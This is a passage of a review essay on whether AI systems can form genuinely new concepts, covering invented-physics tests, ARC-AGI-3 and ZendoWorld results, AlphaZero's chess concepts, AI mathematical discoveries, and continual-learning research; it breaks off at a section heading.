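Invented physics avoids this problem because no textbook contains the answers. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds with different physical laws. In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, as in Newton's physics. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, which would have appeared in the models' training data mainly as a mistake that later physicists corrected. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

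Each run had four stages. The model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and proposed rules that would explain them. It then rewrote the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, used them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and finally looked for mistakes in its own work. Each stage took place in a fresh session that carried over only the model's earlier answers. Two language models judged the answers, and a person settled their larger disagreements.

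The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World, where they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. The F = mv world gives a simple example of such a slip. A cart pushed with constant force for twice as long goes twice as far there, but a model that slipped would answer "four times as far", which is correct under Newton's laws for a cart that starts from rest. When checking their own work, the models reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an earlier one.

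These results are good evidence that the three models, which stronger ones have since replaced, had trouble reasoning consistently from assumptions that contradicted what they had learned. They are weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, because F = mv is a new law that only combines concepts the models already had: *force*, *mass* and *velocity*. AI-Newton, in contrast, had to define mass itself.

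### The argument that language models can't make the leap

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks today's language models could not have invented general relativity, and that more computing power alone would not change this. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction goes from the rule that streets get wet whenever it rains, and the fact that it rained, to the conclusion that the streets are wet. Induction goes from many rainy days with wet streets to the rule. Abduction goes from wet streets to an explanation, such as that it rained overnight. Zahavy is interested in cases where the explanation is a rule that nobody had thought of. He accepts that language models are good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but says their structure prevents them from doing this kind of abduction.

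His case against induction is that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's theory of gravity made excellent predictions, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have been unlikely to develop new concepts of space and time. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new theory either, because it only works out what follows from existing premises.

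Zahavy thinks Einstein got his premises by imagining physical experience. A person in a lift accelerating through deep space would see dropped objects fall to the floor and would feel weight just as they do under gravity. Zahavy argues that a model that has only read about falling can't imagine such an experience. This is a version of Harnad's objection about symbols without grounding. Zahavy proposes giving machines simulated worlds to act in, where they could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

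Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even catch the error that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913, which set them back two years. So a model with the 1911 cutoff might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy has in mind.

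The lack of errors is the stronger part of Zahavy's argument, but a learner can have other reasons to change a theory. AI-Newton, for example, dropped one of its two kinds of mass, which made its theory shorter but no more accurate. Zahavy replies that Einstein's theories became more complicated for years before they became simpler, so a system that optimizes only for brevity might have added a planet instead. This is a good objection to a search that has to improve at every step, but a language model that can explore an unpromising idea for a while doesn't have to search that way.

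The claim about physical experience is weaker. Balani and Panda (2026) cite Max Planck in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. In 1900, Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate an infinite amount of energy, most of it at high frequencies. In Planck's theory, a high-frequency unit is so large that the object rarely has enough heat to emit one, so the total radiated energy is finite. He derived this by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without imagining what anything felt like.

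Balani and Panda describe two other replies to Zahavy. Michael Farmer suggests that some leaps consist of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which requires a good way of representing them but doesn't require a body. A commentator named Zheng-Xin notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations of general relativity from special relativity and quantum field theory, mostly by deduction. A vintage model couldn't follow Feynman's route, because it depends on physics from after 1911, but the route shows that general relativity can be reached without an imaginary lift.

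Balani and Panda have their own explanation of what language models lack, which is that being wrong costs them nothing. They propose that a system can produce a truly new axiom only if

∂E_cost/∂ε > 0,

where ε is the size of its error and E_cost is the physical cost of the operation. In other words, a bigger error must use more energy. A language model with fixed weights doesn't work like this, since a wrong answer takes no more computing than a right one. As evidence they cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin with a model of 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 100% on familiar tasks to 17% on unfamiliar ones, but its average uncertainty about the next token changed by only about 0.016 bits.

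That experiment suggests that the model gave almost no sign when a problem was beyond its abilities, which is a handicap in making discoveries. The experiment doesn't show that a machine must use more and more energy before it can revise its theories. Nobody measured whether Planck's brain used more energy as his difficulties grew, and a programmer can make a system reject any theory that predicts an infinity without changing how much power the system uses. Balani and Panda say they have not tested whether the kind of system they propose would form better hypotheses.

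Their account of the history is also doubtful. Historians of physics generally think the infinity played little part in Planck's work in 1900. He first fitted a formula to new measurements of infrared radiation, then looked for assumptions that would explain it. If so, he began with the kind of induction that Zahavy thinks machines can already do, although the step from a formula to units of energy was still large. On either account, Planck didn't need to imagine a physical sensation, so he remains a counterexample to Zahavy's view.

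### What a success or a failure would prove

If a model trained only on texts written before 1907 came up with the equivalence principle and worked out that gravity must bend light, this would refute the claim that language models can't make such a leap. It would also show that a machine can extend human concepts with at least one that no person had given it. But people would still have supplied the starting concepts and chosen the question, and the examiners would have recognised the answer because they already knew it. Einstein had no such examiner, and the starlight measurements that supported his theory didn't come until 1919, so he had to decide for himself that the idea was worth years of work.

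The examiners would also need to check whether the model was just following their hints. They could write equally suggestive prompts for ideas that failed, such as the planet Vulcan. If the model endorsed Vulcan as readily as curved space, its success with relativity would be very weak evidence that it can reach new ideas on its own.

A failure would prove much less. Asimov Press points out that many physicists, including Michelson himself, still believed in the ether after the Michelson-Morley experiment. A model that did the same would be no worse than most experts of the time. Einstein also spent eight years on general relativity and had Grossmann's help with the mathematics, while a model in such a test may get a few minutes.

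The limited supply of old text is another problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. With present methods, there may never be enough to train a vintage model as strong as the best current ones, so vintage models might keep failing Hassabis's test, and those failures would not show what stronger models could do.

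A series of smaller discoveries would be a more informative test than relativity alone. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models can arrive at inventions and ideas that appeared soon after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. If larger vintage models came closer to more of these, their failure at relativity would seem to result from a lack of capacity. If they improved at language and arithmetic but got no closer to any of these discoveries, Zahavy's claim would be much more convincing.

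## What current AI systems do with unfamiliar problems and open research

Researchers can test the strongest current models fairly by using problems whose answers the models could not have read, such as newly invented games with unpublished rules and open questions in mathematics and science.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which compares AI systems with people on puzzles, has built 135 small video games for a test called ARC-AGI-3 and keeps most of them secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and sometimes a click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

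The designers wanted the games to rely only on core knowledge. They allowed objects that persist and collide, basic geometry such as inside and outside, simple physics such as bouncing, and things that pursue goals. They left out numerals, letters, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player has to build on what she has learned.

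The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions took 100 lines each, the games would fail the check if a joint solution took 100 lines or fewer. This is close to Cao and Yang's first test for a useful concept, but with the opposite aim, because the second game isn't really new when shared concepts shorten the solutions that much.

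Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. A typical person might therefore fail many of the games, even though the foundation says that people can solve 100% of them.

An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the agent took. If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so the total score is not the share of games solved. When the foundation published the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a set of 55 secret games. An agent that matched people on the first level of four such games and completed nothing else would score about the same.

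### Why 62.7% and 99.9% are different tests

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and 99.9% under other conditions.

The two figures for Astra come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software compresses the record when it gets long. OpenAI designed these features for its own models, so only the Standard score can be compared directly with other companies' models.

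TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Sol would have gained from the other conditions too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retained reasoning and compression helped Sol.

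On the same games, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score at maximum effort. Evidently, Astra could work out far more of the rules than its Standard score reflects, and much of the gap arose because it failed to carry forward what it had found. A learner needs to retain the concepts it forms to make much use of them. But nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning, so it isn't clear exactly what the model kept.

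Later results suggest the same thing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition's winning systems run offline and their code is public, so other researchers can look for what people built into them.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The action count excludes the computation between moves, though. That run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

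### The shorthand that Astra invented

While playing, Astra wrote notes in its own notation. In one game with parts that change length, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. Elsewhere it gave short names to controls and recorded where to click for each. ARC Prize describes this as shorthand made up on the spot rather than a complete programming language. Like a library of concepts, the shorthand let Astra name an operation once and then use the name in its plans.

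In another set of runs, Astra could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added separate programs for combat, for moving guards, and for checking its predictions against what happened. The later programs extended the first, much as later functions in DreamCoder's library built on earlier ones. But Astra made a new set of tools for each game, so these runs can't show whether a tool from one game would have helped in another.

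The words in those programs, such as "maze" and "patrol", name human concepts that the model had learned from its training data. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) observes that a language model comes to these games with strong expectations from arcade and video games about what objects mean and what counts as progress. These expectations can save many moves, but if they are wrong, each further action can reinforce the mistake. The designers could control what knowledge their games relied on but not what the players had already learned, so Astra's core set was far larger than the list of core knowledge.

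### How much people prepared the models

The ARC Prize Foundation tested how much human help could raise scores by hiring researchers to write harnesses with access to three of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. So strategies supplied by people could account for nearly all of a good score, but only in games they suited. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness that the foundation filled with as much human knowledge as it could. That harness scored 95.3% on the public games.

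For this reason the official scores come from secret games and exclude specially prepared systems. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind, and this would be hard to detect. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, which used static grids. In Gemini 3's reasoning about one such grid, 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The foundation uses this colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned it.

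OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise to 62.7% came from practice on similar games. Astra still had to work out each secret game on its own. Its result is strong evidence that a machine can discover unfamiliar rules from a few actions, but much weaker evidence that it could do so without people preparing it for the task.

The four questions about learning "on its own" have mixed answers for Astra. Its starting concepts came mostly from human writing, and people designed the games and their order. The game shows when a level is complete, under a rule that people wrote. But with the Standard harness, Astra decided which of its new notes to keep, whereas most earlier systems had a rule or a teacher for that. This decision was easier than it would be in research, because each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and it soon becomes clear when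 a note doesn't help.

### Choosing experiments in ZendoWorld

Scientists often have to run an experiment just to find out what happens. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a test of this skill based on the board game Zendo. The computer hides a rule, such as "an odd number of pieces", and shows one scene that follows it and one that breaks it. Each scene contains one to seven coloured pieces, which can be blocks, wedges or pyramids. The agent designs a new scene, predicts whether it follows the rule and learns the answer. If the prediction was right, the agent may guess the rule. If that guess is wrong, the computer shows a counterexample. The agent can see at most 30 scenes.

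The researchers used 22 rules. The best agent without special knowledge of the game was a simple one that just prompted GPT-5 mini, and it won 44.5% of the time. Two more elaborate agents with the same model did worse. One kept a weighted set of hypotheses and won 13.6%, and the other searched for programs built from concepts it had extracted from the images and won 18.2%. The simple agent won 45.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.2% with Claude Opus 4.8. Nineteen people played six of the rules and won 73.3% of their games, compared with 40% for the simple agent on the same rules. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is a good reason to expect that newer ones would do better here too.

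Part of the difficulty was seeing the pieces. When the agents received written descriptions instead of pictures, the simple agent's win rate rose to 57.6% and the program-writing agent's to 48.5%. They still left about half the games unsolved, so they had trouble finding the rule even when they knew exactly what was in each scene.

One reason was that they chose poor experiments. Suppose an agent thinks a scene will follow the rule with probability p. On average, the answer then provides

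−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to 1 bit if p is 0.5 and only 0.08 if p is 0.99, so an experiment whose result seems certain is hardly worth doing. After about ten scenes, the experiments of the simple agent and of the one that weighed hypotheses provided almost no information. Scenes chosen at random were more useful. The agents tended to build scenes much like those they had already seen, or to test ideas that the evidence had already ruled out.

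The rules of the game may encourage agents to build predictable scenes, because an agent earns a guess only by predicting a scene correctly. But people played under the same rules, and they predicted only 53.9% of their scenes correctly while winning most of their games. The agent that weighed hypotheses predicted 75.2% correctly and won the fewest games. A player running good experiments would predict about 50% of scenes correctly, but so would a confused player, so the win rates are needed to tell them apart.

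People and agents both overcorrected after a counterexample. For the rule "at least three red objects and exactly one pyramid", a person and the simple agent each had nearly the right answer by the seventh guess. After a counterexample, each changed too much instead of keeping the part of the rule that worked, and their later guesses were further from the truth.

The researchers also built a reference agent with vision software trained on the game and a language for stating the game's rules. It won 95.5% of its games and failed only on a rule that its language could not express. This is a small-scale version of Fodor's 1975 argument, since no amount of searching could have produced that rule. Seven of the ten people who tried the rule succeeded. No agent solved it from pictures, but the program-writing agent solved it from written descriptions, probably because researchers had given it a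 language that included comparisons, so it didn't have to add the missing concept itself.

### Do stored skills help with new tasks?

An agent that keeps the skills it learns might avoid starting again with each problem. An early example is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager used the language model GPT-4 to suggest its next task and write a short program for it, then stored the program if it worked. When Voyager had to make unfamiliar items in a new world, it needed fewer attempts with its library of stored programs than with an empty one. But it could make most of the items with the empty library, so the stored skills mainly saved time.

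That is a better result than LEGO-Prover's, whose stored lemmas hardly ever appeared in more than one proof. The tasks may explain the difference, since nearly every tool in Minecraft starts with the same few steps, such as collecting wood, while two math competition problems may have very little in common. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of text about Minecraft, so it could already identify which steps were worth storing.

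Some agents of 2026 store what they learn as a theory of the game they are playing. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that writes a rulebook and a program that simulates the game. It can try out plans in the simulation without using up actions, and it revises the rulebook when a level introduces something new. Because the games involve no chance, one wrong prediction eliminates a rulebook. The others keep their relative odds, so if three rulebooks have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first one fails, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Like any Bayesian update, this can't add a hypothesis, so the agent's progress depends on how well its language model proposes new rulebooks.

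These rulebooks help the agent with later levels of the same game. Transfer from one game to another would be a harder test, but ARC-AGI-3 is poorly suited to it because the designers rejected games that had too much in common. *Schema* (2026) reports that the 25 public games have 183 levels in total, which gives researchers many chances to study reuse within a game but few to study it across games. A better test would use a family of games that share a few hidden mechanics. Researchers could then compare an agent that keeps its library with one whose library is erased after every game, giving both the same amount of computing. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si made that kind of comparison for proofs, and nearly all of the library's apparent benefit disappeared.

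### Chess concepts that people didn't have

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that AI systems will produce theories that work but that nobody understands. He compares these systems to chess engines, whose moves grandmasters trust because the engines win, even when they can't explain the moves. An experiment on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, suggests that people can learn some of what such an engine has learned. AlphaZero is also unusually well suited to studying new concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

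Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity by searching for a direction that separated its activity for lines of play it preferred from its activity for lines it rejected. They kept a candidate concept only if it was both teachable and new. It counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It counted as new if it was easier to describe with patterns from AlphaZero's own games than with patterns from human games.

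Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried different puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Even so, this is better evidence of a new concept than most announcements of AI discoveries provide, because the researchers measured novelty in advance and tested whether other people could use the concept on fresh cases.

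AlphaZero learned chess with very little help from people, who supplied the rules and the design of the network. Winning served as the verifier. But Schut and colleagues, not AlphaZero, identified and named these concepts and decided which were worth teaching.

### New results in science and mathematics

Research systems have produced many new results, some of them decades ago. King describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King credits it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Its discoveries were facts about genes, stated in a vocabulary that biologists had given it.

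AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, adds new methods as well as facts. People give it a problem, a starting program and a way to score the results. A language model suggests changes to the program, and the system keeps the versions that score well and changes them further. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice to 4 × 4 tables takes 7 × 7, or 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's result by expanding the formulas. The procedure is new, but the idea of saving multiplications and the way to count them were Strassen's.

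Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics. Jeannot recounts two cases from 2026. In one of them, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described in February how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem that he had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration. The account comes from Knuth, who knew the problem better than almost anyone, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Knuth had supplied the question and all its terms.

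In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane could not grow much faster than n. The model used tools from algebraic number theory to find a family of counterexamples. According to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply these tools to the problem. OpenAI published the result with remarks by the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Noga Alon.

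This result goes further than the one Knuth described, because mathematicians may be able to use the link between the two fields in other problems. The model would then have given them a new method, though one that connects concepts people already had. Such connections can still be valuable, and King gives a human example. In 1986 Don Swanson linked research on fish oil to research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had connected the two. His hypothesis was new and potentially useful, but it needed no new concept.

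OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. This claim, made in a post about something else, is weak evidence that the proof is correct. Other mathematicians would have to check the proof, and even that wouldn't show whether it contains an idea that others will want to use.

These successes fit the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that current reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and its answers can be checked exactly. Cao and Yang observe something similar, and add that studies have found language models' research ideas to be narrow and mostly recombinations of existing ones. They also claim that no current system would invent the concept of number if it had never seen any mathematics. This may well be true, but nobody has tested it on a model as capable as the best current ones, and training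 such a model on data free of numbers would be very hard.

Jeannot considers it an open question whether AI can make discoveries that change a field's whole framework, and sees little evidence so far that it can. He reasons that language models only recombine what they have learned. This reason is inadequate because, by Rule and Piantadosi's argument, a long enough series of combinations can reach any concept that is a computation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the best-known results answer questions people had asked, in terms people had defined.

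### Measuring whether a concept is new

Researchers have no agreed measure of how new a concept is, so claims that a system has or hasn't formed a new one are hard to settle. Several of the studies above contain partial measures. ARC-AGI-3 compared the lengths of programs, and Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. Both methods require a record of nearly everything people have done in a field, which is much easier to collect for chess than for biology. With a language model, a concept that looks new may also come from an obscure paper in its training data.

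Mathematics offers a more practical approach, because a proof in a formal language lists its definitions explicitly. Researchers could take a proof written by an AI system and replace each use of a new definition with its full meaning. If a 40-page proof grows to 41 pages, the definition was little more than an abbreviation, but if it grows to 400, the definition was important, at least in that proof. They could then count how many later proofs, by people or machines, use the same definition for other problems. The first measurement would take an afternoon, while the second might take years. If the later proofs all came from the same system, they would show only that the concept was useful to that system.

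## What open-ended concept learning would require

Researchers who want machines to keep forming new concepts have proposed adding lasting memory, tasks that the machine sets for itself, learning by acting as well as watching, and some way to judge a concept before it has proved useful. Others expect larger versions of today's models to keep forming concepts without a new design.

### Learning without overwriting

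Continual learning means learning new things over time without losing old ones or the ability to learn more. It is hard for a neural network because the same weights store everything the network has learned. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it gives the right answer, 2, for the input (1, 1). Then it trains on a new task, in which the answer for (1, 0) should be 3. The second input is 0, so only w₁ affects the error. Training raises w₁ to 3, and the network now gives 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't change w₂.

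Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the classic remedies into four families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which in the toy network would lead to 3 and −1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The third family adjusts the direction of each update, and the fourth gives each task its own part of the network.

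Replay works well for language models if the old data is still available. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that mixes a small share of the original text into the new text and raises the learning rate again at the start. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text with almost no loss on the old. Forgetting seems inevitable only when a model trains on new data alone, although Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as no less inevitable in modern language models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago.

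Some apparent forgetting is easy to reverse, because the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped responding to the task in the right way. A model forgets less when it trains on its own attempts than when it trains on examples from elsewhere, which tend to change its behaviour more.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network learned to tell apart a different pair of categories, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 categories allow almost 500,000 pairs. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the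 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned five categories of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still practising the old ones. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a new network that learned the same categories from scratch. Earlier learning helped at first but hurt after 40 categories, and at 100 the experienced network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

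The third experiment used a simulated ant that had to relearn how to walk whenever the floor's friction changed, which happened every 2 million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and after 20 million the ant failed every time.

In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding, the rest had become less diverse, and the weights had often grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. They conclude that lasting learning needs such a random component. This seems too strong, because in their own experiments a simple, non-random penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well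 for the ant, whose weights became too small for it to settle into a good way of walking.

These networks were small, and the researchers considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive, so it is unclear how soon a large model would lose plasticity, or whether it would at all. Companies can also train a new network on the old and new data together each time, and may then never train one long enough for it to lose plasticity. Each retraining costs millions of dollars.

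### Memory outside the weights

Many AI systems in 2026 have fixed weights after release and store new knowledge in a long context, notes or programs. In tests of such memory, recall is easily mistaken for learning. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a system that answers questions about a history it was given shows only that it can remember and use information. To show learning, a test must find that feedback improves the system's later behaviour compared with a matched control.

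*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. One column is unhelpfully named "vrf", and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for making fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

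The researchers run each system with and without its memory and calculate

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

An agent that scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because 0.15 is a quarter of the 0.6 it could have added. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4% on average across six tasks. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and ACE, a dedicated memory system that cost more to run than any other, gained 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

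Newer models have improved on a different test. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays a little-known board game ten times and takes notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts the score the model gets when it plays only two games. In July 2026, the difference was close to zero or negative, so practice did not help. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it played ten games instead of two, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

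An outside audit had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI chose not to make the agents clean up their notes, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so on their own. This makes the test more relevant to self-extension, since a system that keeps adding concepts has to decide which ones to revise or drop.

These results support neither side of an earlier dispute. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would last for years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Models now learn from their notes, but the gains on Epoch AI's test come from one game. Neither test requires a model to form a new concept. A model that discovers that "vrf" means "verified" learns a fact about a database using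 concepts it already had.

Some researchers still want the network itself to change after release. Google's prototype Hope has parts that update at different speeds, so some can follow the immediate context while others preserve stable patterns. Gabe Goodhart, IBM's chief architect for open AI innovation, says in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that Hope does not solve forgetting. He also points out that fixed weights have an advantage, since a model that worked yesterday should work today.

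### Tasks neither too easy nor too hard

A learner that sets its own tasks has to avoid those it can already do or has no chance of doing. POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang and colleagues, does this with two-legged walkers and obstacle courses. It changes courses at random, for example by widening a gap or adding a stump, and tests a walker on each new course. It rejects a course as too hard if the walker scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300. Among the rest, it favours the courses that differ most from earlier ones. Each accepted course gets its own walker, which then practises there.

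POET also tries walkers from one course on another. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground with a bent knee. A copy of it had to stand up to get over stumps on another course, and when POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it soon walked better than the original. The intermediate courses enabled POET to solve some courses that the same learning algorithm could not solve when it trained on them directly.

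Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, defines the right difficulty differently. A language model writes programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. Its reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that succeed, or 0 if none do. A puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This formula alone would also reward puzzles that can only be solved by guessing, so the system accepts only programs that give the same output each time they run on the same input.

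A more general rule is based on curiosity. Cao and Yang describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's version, which rewards a learner for getting better at compressing what it has seen. If the learner needs 1,000 bits to store its experience before an update and 900 afterwards, its reward is 100. It gets no reward for random noise or for patterns it has already mastered, because neither becomes easier to compress.

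People have plenty of unsolved problems to give a machine, but most are far too hard to start with, and E.C. and AI-Newton both failed without easy tasks. If people also supplied easier versions, the machine might not need to invent its own tasks, but they would have to know which intermediate steps lead to the solution. A self-generated curriculum can find such steps without anyone knowing them in advance, but so far only within limits that people set. POET, for instance, could generate endless obstacle courses for its walkers, but no other kind of task, such as counting.

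### Watching and acting

A machine that only watches has trouble telling causation from correlation. If a lamp always comes on when a bell rings, the bell may switch on the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. A machine that can ring the bell itself will soon find out which. But a machine that learns only by acting may waste thousands of attempts on things it could have learned by watching.

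Dupoux and colleagues propose a design that combines the two. System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M decides how they work together. A robot learning to open jars might use them like this:

1. System A watches people open jars, learns a compact description of what it sees, and learns to predict how a lid will move.
2. System B uses those predictions to try out movements in simulation, so it needs fewer real attempts.
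3. A lid that moves in an unexpected way produces a large prediction error. This draws System B to explore that lid, which gives System A new data.
4. System M monitors signals such as error and uncertainty. It switches the robot between watching, acting and replaying stored experiences, much as engineers now switch a model between stages of training.

System M does not change during the robot's life. This resembles Turing's answer to how a machine with fixed rules can learn, except that the rules would come from simulated evolution. A set of parameters φ, like genes, determines System M and the starting state of the other two systems. Each simulated robot learns throughout its life and then receives a score, and an outer process adjusts φ to produce robots with better scores.

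The outer process gets only one result to learn from in each robot's whole life, so Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives. A million lives of one hour each would take 114 years on one simulator, or about six weeks on 1,000. They call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away. People would still define the score and build the environments.

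Parts of the design exist. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, 2026) describes a model for robots by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that responds to prediction errors while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than predicted.

In the best-known experiment in favour of learning by acting, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) let one kitten walk around a striped drum while its movements pulled a second kitten around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kittens learned normally to guide their paws by sight. This finding about movement in cats may not extend to abstract concepts. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn how to experiment just by imitating an expert's experiments, and can then use the strategy to discover causes that never appeared in its training data. A language model is trained on descriptions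 of many experiments, so it may need less experience of its own than a kitten does, at least for questions that people have already tested.

### Sutton's OaK

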